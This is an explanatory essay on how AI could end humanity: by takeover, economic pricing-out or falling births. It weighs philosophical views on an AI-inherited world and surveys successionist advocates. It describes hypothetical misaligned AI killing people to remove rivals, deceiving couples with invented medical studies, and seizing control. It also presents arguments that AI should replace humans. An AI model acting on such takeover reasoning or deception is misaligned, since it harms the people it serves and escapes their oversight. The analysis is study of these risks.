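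These add up to slightly less than 25%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly another 25%, bringing expected deaths to about half of all people.

The first row depends on several guesses. Greenblatt thinks that shielding people would delay the AI's expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, and would lose it less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to accept this loss, but a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the systems are impatient, are racing one another, or never act on it. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient. He then raises the chance of survival somewhat, because some systems might care a great deal or not want to expand quickly.

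In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, you buy peaches rather than spending 1% of your fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the galaxies an AI could reach might still be a whole galaxy, and the AI might have a better use for it. Greenblatt answered that he meant the kind of caring that makes you willing to give up a small amount of resources no matter how much you have. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

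An AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to leave any of it to us, but one that gives some weight to the wishes of whoever is already there might let us stay. Both are possible, and nobody knows which training would produce. Greenblatt thinks the second kind of caring could arise fairly naturally, since humans have it to some degree. Several commenters thought he was generalising from a single example.

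*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects on different grounds. An AI that wanted to preserve people might still want to change them first, much as humans preserving nature might remove the mosquitoes. It might digitise everyone's brain to save space, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. These are reasons to fear survival as well as extinction. Estimates of extinction risk can also depend heavily on what counts as survival. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI uploads them against their will and they would still object after reflection, but those uploads would be survivors under MacAskill's definition of the human lineage.

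Other parties might also reward the AI for keeping people alive. Greenblatt mentions aliens that the AI might meet later, and "acausal trade", in which two agents who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. For example, civilisations elsewhere that had kept control of their own AI might reward systems that spared their makers. A commenter replied that some of these parties might want humans frozen in perfect condition, or kept in a zoo. Relying on such rewards is fragile because it requires distant strangers who care about humans, an AI that accepts this kind of bargain, and no other party that offers more and has worse plans for humans.

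An AI would also have a security motive for killing people, even though keeping them alive would take few of its resources. MIRI points out that people could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals. This motive is strongest for an AI only slightly more capable than humanity, since a far more capable one would have little to fear. It wouldn't apply to everyone, because a fishing village with no computers can't build a rival. The AI might therefore kill most people and ignore the rest, who would survive unless its later construction destroyed their environment.

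MacAskill's 80% and Greenblatt's 75% aren't directly comparable, because Greenblatt considers only takeovers by misaligned systems, while MacAskill considers all disempowerment. MacAskill expects that in most cases of disempowerment, people would feel fairly content with the result. MIRI, by contrast, holds that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. Most of the disagreement is about whether an AI that nobody managed to align would still care about people slightly, and in a way that kept them alive. There is very little direct evidence on this, so it's hard to justify confidence in either answer.

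### Being priced out

People could also die in a growing economy without any takeover. In the extreme case of the gradual disempowerment discussed earlier, which Kulveit and colleagues call "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become more expensive even as the economy produces more of almost everything. A field, for example, will tend to go to AI firms if they can earn more from it than a farmer can.

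A shrinking share of the economy isn't enough to make humans die out. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average person has an income of 20,000 and needs 5,000 for food, housing and energy. The population stays constant, the economy grows by 10% a year, and people's share of its income falls by 8% a year, so their average income still rises by 1.2% a year (1.10 × 0.92 = 1.012). The cost of necessities rises by 5% a year because AI firms want the same land and power.

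| Year | Size of economy | People's share of income | Income per person | Cost of necessities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 19% | 25,400 | 13,300 |
| 38 | 37.4 | 4% | 31,500 | 31,900 |

By year 38, the average person can no longer afford to live, even though the economy is 37 times larger and incomes have risen every year. Many people would have reached that point earlier, because at least half the population usually earns less than the average.

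In general, average income falls below subsistence when

*sY*/*N* < *c*

where *Y* is the economy's total income, *s* is the share that goes to people, *N* is the number of people, and *c* is what one person needs to stay alive. If the economy grows at rate *g*, people's share falls at rate *d* and the cost of necessities rises at rate *p*, this will happen eventually whenever (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*) is less than 1 + *p*. If necessities in the example rose by only 1% a year, people would go on getting slightly richer for ever, even as their share of the economy approached zero.

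So the danger depends on how scarce land and energy become and on who owns them. If people still owned most of the land, its rising price would make them richer, and farmers could eat their own crops. The people in the table must have already sold their land or never owned any. Such sales could easily happen, because each seller gets a very good price and can't know what food will cost her grandchildren.

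Most people today depend on wages. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports Barnett's estimate of roughly a 33% chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 67% chance within a century. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), wages rise at first and then stagnate or collapse, much as in the model described earlier. People would not necessarily starve in either case, since they could live on state payments, as many pensioners do.

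By year 38, giving every person enough to live on would take about 4.3% of the economy's income, down from 25% at the start. People already receive 4.2%, so a 1% tax on the AI economy would more than cover the difference. If people starved, it would be because nobody with the power to collect this tax was willing to. It might also be that people had lost their influence over the state, as described earlier, before they ran out of money.

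Kulveit and colleagues also warn that markets might stop making the things people need, and the tax wouldn't solve this problem. An insulin factory has large fixed costs. If an AI firm would pay far more for the building and chemicals than customers spend on insulin, the owner may sell. Patients might then have money but no insulin to buy. A government could keep the factory open, but it would have to do the same for seeds, water treatment, spare parts and much else.

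Economists often answer that someone who is worse at everything can still offer something in trade, a result known as comparative advantage. MIRI replies that after the car arrived, people turned surplus horses into glue rather than keep trading with them for the work they did least badly, and that how many survived depended on sentiment. Horses did survive in large numbers, though, because many people like riding them.

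Being priced out could kill an enormous number of people, but it would be less likely to kill everyone. As a population shrinks, the cost of supporting it falls, and a few thousand people growing their own food might not need to buy anything. For them to die too, someone or something would have to take their land. Obedient AI police might evict them for an owner with a valid title, or an AI might take the land regardless of who owned it. The second case would be a takeover, and the people evicted in the first would find it very hard to tell the difference.

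### Too few births

The human population could also shrink even if everyone were well fed. The United Nations estimated world fertility at about 2.25 children per woman in 2024, down from about 3.3 in 1990. A population with low child mortality needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, and more than half of countries are below that. The world's population is still growing, partly because so many people are young, and the UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

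If women have *f* children on average, each generation is about *f*/2.1 times the size of the one before. After *n* generations, a population of 8 billion becomes

8 billion × (*f*/2.1)<sup>*n*</sup>

At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last. At 0.7, close to South Korea's rate in 2023, it is one-third. The table is based on 30-year generations and leaves out migration, longer lives and the delay before a low birth rate reduces the total population.

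| Children per woman | Time to fall to 1 million people | Time to fall to 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 22 generations, or about 660 years | 35 generations, or about 1,050 years |
| 0.7 | 8 generations, or about 240 years | 13 generations, or about 390 years |

A million people is still far from extinction, and even 5,000 might be enough to recover if Vermeer is right about how few people are needed. To end in extinction, the decline would have to continue through all these generations, including those who lived among empty cities and knew what was happening.

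Low fertility would also have to affect every group to cause extinction, and fertility varies a lot between groups. The Amish in North America and the ultra-Orthodox in Israel have far more children than their neighbours. Suppose 1% of the world's people average three children per woman and their descendants do the same, while everyone else averages 1.4. The total population would fall from 8 billion to about 1.4 billion after six generations, when the high-fertility and low-fertility groups would be almost the same size. It would then start to grow again, reaching about 3 billion after ten generations.

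The habit has to pass from parents to children. In this example, if three in ten of the group's children left and lived like everyone else, the group would only just replace itself, and if more left, it would shrink too. AI might increase the number who leave, for instance by making the outside world more tempting. But groups that reject the technology would lose fewer members to it, so later generations would come increasingly from families that AI had not drawn away. This selection process is like the ones described earlier, except that it works in humanity's favour. Extinction through low fertility alone therefore looks unlikely unless something also limits the groups that want children.

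AI companions are often suggested as a reason birth rates might fall further. A chatbot that is always patient and available could leave people less interested in finding a partner, and most children are still born to couples. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it affects births is weak. Companions based on capable language models spread widely only in the 2020s. A woman who started using one at 20 in 2023 will turn 40 in 2043, and researchers will need roughly that long to see how it affected the size of her family. A link between companion use and being single wouldn't show that companions keep people single, because being single may lead people to use them.

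Birth rates also began to fall too early for AI companions to be the main cause. Many rich countries dropped below replacement in the 1970s, and South Korea fell below one child per woman in 2018. AI could also raise birth rates. Robots that did housework and watched toddlers at night would remove some of the reasons people give for stopping at one child, and better fertility treatment would help people who start late.

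In 2025 Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University, said that the world's population could fall to about 100 million by 2300 or 2380, because people won't want children who have no prospect of a job once AI does nearly all the work. For the population to fall from 8 billion to 100 million by 2300, world fertility would have to drop almost at once to about 1.3 children per woman and stay there. For 2380, it would have to drop to about 1.45. Several large countries are already in that range or below it, so these rates aren't implausible. But if the decline began only in 2100, from 10 billion people, reaching 100 million by 2300 would take a worldwide average of about 1.05 children per woman for two centuries.

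Kak's reason for the decline is less convincing than his arithmetic. Birth rates tend to dip in recessions, which supports him a little. But some of the highest birth rates today are in countries such as Niger, where few people have a formal job and few parents can expect one for their children. Parents who no longer had to work might also have more time for a family. His forecast also ignores high-fertility groups, which would matter a great deal over 300 years. Even if he is right, a fall to 100 million people, about the population of Vietnam, would be extraordinary but not close to extinction.

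### Speed and reversibility

| Route | Rough time to extinction | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Killing after a takeover | Months, or up to centuries if the AI expands slowly | Mainly the AI's own motives |
| Being priced out | Decades | Taxes and transfers, secure land rights, or farming outside the market |
| Too few births | Several centuries, or more than a thousand years | Any generation in which enough people have larger families |

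These differences in speed limit what we can learn from the published estimates. MacAskill's figure is for survival past 2100. Even if nobody had another child after today, babies born this year would be only 74 by then, so a species dying out through low fertility would still count as having survived. An 80% chance of lasting until 2100 is therefore compatible with almost any view about whether humanity would eventually disappear in a replacement scenario. Greenblatt looks 300 years ahead, but he excludes cases in which people make an informed choice to die out.

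Low fertility is the easiest of the three to reverse. A population of one million in which women averaged three children would grow back to 8 billion in about 25 generations. People priced out of the market can also recover if they regain an income or some land before they starve. After a takeover, survivors would have much less influence over whether they recovered, because the AI could undo whatever they tried.

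The slower routes could also make the faster ones more dangerous. Vermeer's team doubted that AI could kill everyone, largely because humans are so numerous and widely spread. After centuries of low birth rates, the last million people might live in a few cities where AI systems grow the food and run the water supply. A pathogen or power failure that humanity would easily survive today could then kill everyone.

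## Would a world inherited by AI be a catastrophe?

Suppose that in the year 3000 a trillion AI minds live around the solar system and no humans are left. This world could have come about through a takeover, in which AI systems killed eight billion people within a year in the twenty-first century. It could also have come about through replacement, in which the human population dwindled over several centuries without being attacked. To judge either history, it helps to separate what happened to the people from how good the later world is.

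Torres calls it the consensus view that extinction is bad at least to the extent that it makes people suffer or die early against their will. On an "equivalence" view, which Torres holds, these harms are all that makes extinction bad, and the state of the world in the year 3000 is irrelevant. On a "further-loss" view, the absence of people afterwards is a further loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that the step from 99% of people dying to everyone dying is much worse than the step from peace to 99% dying, because only the last step destroys everything that later generations would have had.

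Parfit's reasoning fits a catastrophe that leaves the world empty, but its implications are less clear if machines carry on. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them horribly and too early. The difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. Much of the disagreement about an AI-inherited world is about whether machines could count as those survivors.

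### If only welfare counts

An impartial welfarist cares only about how well lives go, whoever is living them. Bostrom takes roughly this position in his 2004 paper. He notes that people already live among large, complicated entities, such as multinational companies, that they mostly value only for what they do for someone. When a company is no use to anybody, its owners close it, and nobody thinks the company itself has suffered. Bostrom thinks an unconscious machine civilisation would be like a world of companies with no customers. He says explicitly that replacing biological humans is not what would make such a world valueless, because it seems to make no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

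Even if the drudges in his "all work and no fun" scenario are conscious, he calls their world radically impoverished because it lacks things people enjoy for their own sake, such as friendship, humour and games.

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett applies impartial welfarism to AI systems that don't share human preferences. He starts from total utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest possible sum of welfare. Total utilitarians usually want to prevent human extinction because it would mean that an enormous number of happy lives were never lived. An asteroid that killed everyone would have that effect, but AI systems that wiped us out would probably build a civilisation of their own. Barnett therefore thinks it is unclear, on this view, whether making AI share human preferences does any good.

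The usual reply is that unaligned systems would want something pointless, like paperclips. Barnett answers that achieving a seemingly arbitrary goal can bring real satisfaction. Wanting a luxury wristwatch is not obviously nobler than wanting paperclips, but the pleasure of getting one still counts. A civilisation of conscious paperclip-makers could therefore be full of happy individuals. He also expects AI systems to pick up many human ideas about what is worthwhile, because developers train them largely on human data.

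He also doesn't think human control would serve total utilitarianism especially well. Few people want to create happy beings for their own sake, and when people do create large numbers of conscious creatures, they do so mostly for food. People also like to preserve wild places, even where a data centre could house many contented minds.

Adding things up this way has uncomfortable results. If each of the trillion machine minds has a hundred good years, the total is 100 trillion years. If the takeover kills eight billion people and each loses forty years, the loss is 320 billion years, about a third of 1% of that total. A one-percentage-point change in the chance that the machines are conscious would then matter about three times as much as killing everyone alive. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt total utilitarianism.

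### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further than Barnett and argues that humanity has a reason to bring about its own replacement. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and the decay of old age.

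Shiller's argument begins with a hypothetical generation that gets slightly richer from pollution that badly damages the climate. Its choice changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the people who later suffer would never have existed otherwise. Most of us still think the choice is wrong. Shiller says that if it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small gain, it is hard to explain why we would have no reason to make it much better for a small sacrifice. He calls the idea that we do have such a reason the Future Beneficence Principle.

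Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial creatures might use them to live far better lives than we do. Shiller concludes that once we can build such creatures, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them. He has a gentle process in mind, in which nobody would be killed, forced or forbidden to have children, and each generation might be smaller than the one before. The last people would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims only that this would be the good and decent thing to do, and leaves open whether we would have a duty to do it.

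He answers three objections:

- Human limitations may give our lives depth. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial creatures limitations too, and could choose better ones. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery.
- We could improve human beings instead. He thinks it would probably be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space.
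- Humans add to the world's diversity. Artificial creatures could be more diverse than people are, he says, and a few small human communities could remain if the species itself was worth keeping.

The last reply weakens Shiller's conclusion. He is thinking about the Earth's resources, where land that feeds people might instead support happier beings. But civilisation uses only a tiny share of the solar system's resources, as MacAskill estimated. If artificial creatures can live elsewhere in the solar system, they would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth to several billion people, so there would be little reason for humans to die out.

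Shiller's principle also applies only if it requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. He admits that people might expect the last generations to feel despair, but sees no reason why they must. That is a guess about psychology, and some philosophers think it is badly wrong, for reasons discussed below. Shiller accepts that a reader could treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He suggests that the most promising one to reject is that we could build such minds or know that we had.

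Even if his argument succeeds, it gives very little support to the takeover history, where the successors weren't designed to have wonderful lives and the harm to existing people was as great as it could be. The replacement history doesn't fit his argument much better, because companies bought those systems to do accounts and drive lorries, and nobody checked whether they were happy.

### Does it matter what the successors want?

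Another view is that the value of the future depends on whether AI successors care about the right things. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed this in a 2018 post that *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later examined. He distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether it wants good things. An AI could deserve kindness and still want to fill the galaxy with something worthless, while one with no feelings might want to fill it with happy beings. Christiano thinks that what an AI wants matters much more for the long-run future than what it feels.

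Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, thinks companies are as good a comparison for AI as children are. Many people expect to be pleased with whatever their AI descendants do, and he thinks they are picturing AI as children. He finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and pursuing some strange version of profit. He also worries that developers will be able to make systems seem so sympathetic that people who doubt such a system deserves the universe will look like monsters, even if they are right.

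Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be "good successors", meaning that he would rather hand them the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 1, a future with a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9. His main reason for thinking some unaligned AIs would meet this standard is the golden rule. We would want an alien species to treat us decently if it could decide whether we ever existed, so perhaps we should be willing to do the same for minds very unlike ours.

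He has a stranger version of this argument, which he calls insane. Suppose every civilisation afraid of building a bad AI instead simulated the evolution of another species and gave that species control of the real world. Each civilisation would lose its own home but might gain one inside somebody else's simulation, and none would have to risk extinction. Selfish civilisations could cheat by keeping their homes, so the simulators would test each species first and release only those willing to do the same for others. A civilisation deciding whether to give up its world couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these tests.

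One reader objected that a species that had passed such a test would share much of our morality, so it would be an AI partly aligned by an unusual method. That seems right, and it makes the argument less useful for judging systems that companies build for other purposes. Christiano guessed that finding a good unaligned successor could recover about 25% of the value that humanity would lose by failing at alignment, but said that more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90%.

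He would still much prefer an aligned AI, because it keeps other choices open. If people stay in charge, they can decide later to hand the world over to machines, but they can't undo a handover. A commenter made the same point to Barnett. Barnett replied that keeping the choice open is valuable only if the people who keep it will choose well, and that those people will be replaced anyway, because each generation dies and leaves the world to another whose values may be different. For example, hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago.

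Another commenter, Rohin, answered with a small model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and that human values are a random 1,000 of them, including his own. An AI that gives equal weight to all human values gives his a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI has some other random selection of *S* values. The chance that his are among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/*S*. Their expected weight is

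(*S*/1,000,000) × (1/*S*) = 1/1,000,000

so by his own standards the aligned AI is a thousand times better.

The result depends on the unaligned AI's values being random, which Barnett denies. If training on human data meant that half of the AI's values came from the human thousand, the expected weight of Rohin's values would rise to about 1/2,000, and the aligned AI would be only twice as good. So the disagreement is mostly about how much of human morality an unaligned AI would retain from its training, which nobody has measured well. Future humans would also have bodies and childhoods like ours and share our history, which Rohin thinks makes them more likely than an unaligned AI to agree with him.

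Even small differences in values could matter a lot. Another commenter argued that most of the value in a vast future would come from whoever deliberately tried to create good lives, because a computer built to do that could produce far more value than one that produced it as a by-product. A civilisation in which one mind in a hundred cared about creating good lives might then be much better than one in which nobody did. Barnett replied that a happy life is worth as much when someone pursues it selfishly. That is true, but selfish minds may have no reason to create happy lives beyond their own.

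### Whether anybody is there

Disagreement about machine consciousness affects all of this. On the simplest welfarist view, the expected value of the machines' future is

*p* × *n* × *w*

where *p* is the chance that the machines are conscious, *n* is how many of them there are, and *w* is how good an average life is for them. Suppose that the alternative is a future of 10 billion people whose lives are worth 1 each. A trillion machines with equally good lives would be worth more in expectation even if the chance that they were conscious was only 5%, since 5% of a trillion is 50 billion. People who dislike gambling with the whole future could reasonably refuse that trade.

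It also matters whether *w* is positive or negative. A reader of Barnett's essay suggested that fear and stress might help keep clever minds at work, in which case they might be common among AI workers. If the average machine life were slightly worse than nothing, it would be better for the machines to be unconscious.

Matthew Barnett gives two reasons to think that advanced AI systems will be conscious. The first is that consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Many people think octopuses are conscious, and our last common ancestor with them was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. The second is that several prominent theories describe consciousness in terms that software could satisfy. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when a mind broadcasts it widely among its specialised parts. In *Matthew Barnett's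 Shortform*, Barnett says he would happily bring unaligned AI systems into the legal system, partly because he thinks they are likely to be conscious.

The octopus comparison suggests that consciousness doesn't need a human sort of brain, but it doesn't show that a chip could be conscious. Octopuses and humans have very different brains, but both are living animals with neurons and bodies to protect. Some theories also count against conscious computers. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of cause and effect inside a system, so an ordinary computer would have almost none, whatever program it ran.

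Shiller offers a different argument in a footnote. If artificial parts can do everything neurons do, engineers could build creatures that act just as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to think they feel as we do. This argument is stronger for a faithful copy of a brain than for a commercial AI system, which may produce similar behaviour in a very different way.

As of 2026, researchers have no accepted test for consciousness in machines, and they disagree about whether the right kind of computation would be enough to produce it. Asking the systems doesn't help much, because a system trained on billions of pages of human writing can describe heartbreak fluently whether or not it has ever felt anything.

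Market competition won't necessarily favour conscious systems either. Barnett expects that under human control, whether AI workers were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious ones did the work more cheaply. He thinks the same would be true under AI control, so neither future would obviously contain more consciousness. In the replacement scenario, then, people choosing between brands of accounting software could unknowingly help determine whether any conscious beings exist in the year 3000.

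Some utilitarians avoid the problem by counting the satisfaction of preferences instead of experiences. Barnett points out that on their view, a machine's success might matter even if it felt nothing. But these utilitarians have to say which machines have preferences that count. A chess program in some sense prefers to win, yet hardly anyone thinks we wrong it by switching it off mid-game.

### The people who are alive now

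On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. The takeover history is then about as bad as an outcome could be, since eight billion people who wanted to live die in it. In the replacement history, nobody dies early, and the children people didn't have never exist to miss anything. As Torres notes, the philosopher Jan Narveson accepted this consequence and concluded that we have no obligation to keep humanity going. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century total utilitarian, took the opposite view, calling a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". His reason might no longer apply if happy machines took the missing children's place.

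On this view, the replacement history still harms real people, such as the translator who trained for five years and never worked, and the voter whose government stopped listening to her. These losses could add up to a great deal over several centuries. But they come from poverty and powerlessness, and would be just as bad if humanity later recovered.

Barnett finds this approach more convincing than caring about the species itself. He thinks human extinction would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die, and he doesn't think it would be far worse than everyone dying of old age over several decades, which will happen anyway without much better medicine.

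A view that counts what existing people lose must also count what they gain. Barnett cites a model by the economist Chad Jones, who asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the wealth AI might bring. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money stops making life better. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, and AI would make everyone 20 times richer.

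| How much extra income helps | Value of a year after AI | Highest risk of death worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of income helps equally: 6 + ln *c* | 9.0 | 33% |
| Gains run out quickly: 7 − 1/*c* | 6.95 | 14% |

Here *c* is income as a multiple of today's. The last column shows the risk at which a chance of the better life is worth exactly as much as the present one. In the second row, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only one in seven, because a year of life could never be worth more than 7. If AI instead doubled the years a person had left without making them any better, a risk of up to 50% would be worth taking by the same arithmetic.

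These figures apply to a gamble that someone takes for herself. An 80-year-old with cancer might accept it, while her granddaughter, who has seventy years to lose, might not. A company that built the system would be taking the gamble for both of them. This matters to contractualists, who hold that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Torres quotes Finneron-Burns as saying that extinction would not be wrong on this view if it had no involuntary bad effects on current people's interests. A takeover fails that test, and the replacement history probably does too, because many people lost their jobs and influence without agreeing to it.

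The strict person-affecting view has trouble with Shiller's pollution case, because the people who suffer from the damaged climate wouldn't have existed without the pollution. It has the same trouble with a world of miserable machines. If those machines exist only because humanity declined, their suffering makes things worse for nobody who would otherwise have existed. Few people would accept that conclusion, so a plausible version of the view probably has to count the misery of future beings, even if it doesn't count the happiness lost when possible beings never exist.

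### Keeping humanity going

A fourth group of philosophers thinks humanity's continuation matters in itself. Samuel Scheffler asks his readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that the world will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Most people find this horrifying, even though it wouldn't shorten their own lives. A cancer researcher might see little point in continuing work that would take decades to help anyone. In *Death and the Afterlife*, an extract printed in Boston Review, Scheffler concludes that, in a specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the human race. If humanity were about to disappear, we would find it much harder to care about other things.

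Scheffler also imagines that everyone has become infertile, so that humanity ends without anyone dying early. The replacement scenario ends in a similar way. If he is right about how people would react, the last generations might find their lives empty however comfortable they were, and what Shiller calls a "comparatively small cost" would be very large.

Machines might prevent this. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that some of the meaning in our lives depends on human-like lives continuing after us, and that artificial beings could live such lives. This might console a mathematician, if a machine would one day finish her proof, but it wouldn't much console the cancer researcher, since machines don't get cancer. How the last people felt would probably depend on whether they saw the machines as their children or as the things that had taken their jobs.

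In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to survive, and his argument doesn't rely on anybody's feelings. One reason is that survival would allow more happy lives, which machines could supply. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to something with final value is to sustain it. Similarly, we protect a great painting for its own sake, not to have as many paintings as possible, and we wouldn't think it all right to burn that painting because a better one existed.

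Finneron-Burns points out a difficulty with such comparisons. Someone can preserve the Great Sphinx without ever making another sphinx, but people die, so humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees keep growing. Valuing humanity therefore commits us to having at least some more children, though not to any particular number, and a few million people would presumably be enough. In her own view, intelligent life that continues without any humans is no better than extinction.

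Barnett calls this concern for the species "human species preservationism" and rejects it for two reasons. First, it can do great harm to existing people. Someone who held it might delay a cure for ageing by a hundred years, letting billions die, to lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Second, it discriminates by species, because it rules out in advance that a machine civilisation could be equally valuable. Shiller similarly compares our attachment to humanity with biases in favour of one's own race or sex.

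The first objection applies only to people who think the species outweighs almost everything else. Frick could hold that humanity has final value without thinking that it is worth billions of lives. The comparison with racism is harder to answer, but parents also favour their own children over better-behaved ones, and most people don't consider that a prejudice. Handfield thinks the main reasons for prolonging our species are partial in this way, and arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually weigh against continuing, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. Partial reasons might justify choosing to have human children instead of building artificial ones, but they would be a poor excuse for destroying conscious machines that already existed.

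### The same world, reached in two ways

The table applies the four positions to both histories. The middle columns assume that the machines are conscious and live well.

| Position | Takeover | Slow replacement | If the machines feel nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial welfarism | A terrible crime, but perhaps a good outcome overall | Perhaps a good outcome | Both are catastrophes |
| Successors must share human values | Probably a catastrophe | Depends on which values competition left in place | A catastrophe, unless they create others who can feel |
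| Person-affecting | A catastrophe | Bad for those who lost work and influence, but extinction adds nothing | No difference |
| Humanity matters in itself | A catastrophe | A catastrophe, unless the machines count as carrying humanity on | Both are catastrophes |

Under all four positions, a takeover is terrible for the people in it, and its result might be good only under impartial welfarism. The positions differ much more on peaceful replacement. Someone unsure which position is right therefore has a stronger reason to call the takeover a catastrophe than to call the replacement one, even though both lead to identical worlds in the year 3000.

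A violent takeover doesn't necessarily make the later world itself worse. Many people alive today descend from conquerors who massacred the previous inhabitants of their land. The massacres were dreadful, but we don't usually think that a child born there now has a less valuable life because of them. By the same reasoning, the machines' lives in the year 3000 would be worth as much after a takeover as after a replacement, and the killing would be a separate harm.

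This reasoning is less convincing if humanity is the sort of continuing enterprise described earlier, which machines might carry on after a replacement but not after a takeover. On this view, even if the machines lived equally well in both cases, how the transition happens can change whether the outcome is a catastrophe, as well as adding to the harm.

Deception makes a peaceful transition look more like a violent one. Suppose the birth rate fell because an AI system used invented medical studies to persuade couples that their children would be born in terrible pain. Nobody would die early, and the couples might never find out they had been deceived. A welfarist who counts only experiences would see little difference between this and a decline that involved no deception. But these couples wanted children and didn't have them because of a lie. A contractualist would say the system had wronged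 them as surely as if it had used force.

Consent would remove that complaint, but no generation can consent for all the others. Suppose everyone alive in 2100 voted to let humanity dwindle. People born in 2300 would grow up among empty cities and might wish the vote had gone the other way. They could still choose to have large families if humans still had enough land and influence to raise them. Otherwise, they would have to live with the earlier generation's decision.

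How the transition happens is also evidence about what the successors are like. Systems that killed eight billion people to get some land probably don't care much about other minds, so they might treat the weaker minds among themselves just as badly. The takeover would therefore be a reason to expect a worse world in the year 3000. A peaceful replacement is only slightly more encouraging, because the systems that looked after the last old people could have given them the same care whether they were kind or just carrying out a contract.

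## Who argues that AI should succeed humanity, and what do critics answer?

Successionism is the view that it would be good or right for AI to succeed humanity. The philosopher Shiller defends it, but most of its best-known advocates work in technology. They disagree about what should happen to the people still here. Some accept that humans would die out, while others expect people to live on in retirement or become partly digital.

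### From "Mind Children" to the Worthy Successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea that AI should succeed humanity in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which treats intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Moravec as saying he is less alarmed than many people because the machines will be "ourselves in more potent form". He thought they could give humanity a comfortable retirement before it faded away.

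The economist Robin Hanson expects something closer to coexistence, at least for a while. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of uploads in which ordinary humans live on their investments. He has also argued that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future, since our biological descendants may also hold values we would dislike.

Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable, though the successors might be augmented humans. He describes it as a stage in the history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed things. He says parents can make an intelligent child without understanding intelligence, but a designer who understood it could change it much faster. In the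 summary of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends embracing this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Today's AI systems don't fit his account of design very well, because developers train them on enormous amounts of data and understand only a little of what happens inside them.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. In the tenets that Kulveit quotes, Verdon claims that matter tends to organise itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, and that e/acc should help this along. Even if the physics is right, it doesn't explain why anyone should help. A forest fire releases energy much faster than a living forest does, but that isn't a reason to start more fires.

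Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He held a symposium on this theme in 2025, according to a WIRED report that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted in part. In his invitation, he made clear that the event was not about AI that serves humanity forever as a tool.

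These advocates could want different policies. Someone who shared Faggella's standard might support slowing AI development until a system met it, while Verdon wants development to go as fast as possible. Sutton doubts that anyone should set such a standard. When Patel suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values everyone could agree on. He thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way you want.

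### The New York symposium

Faggella held another Worthy Successor symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The event was by invitation only, and the organisers admitted her on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. She reports that attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy.

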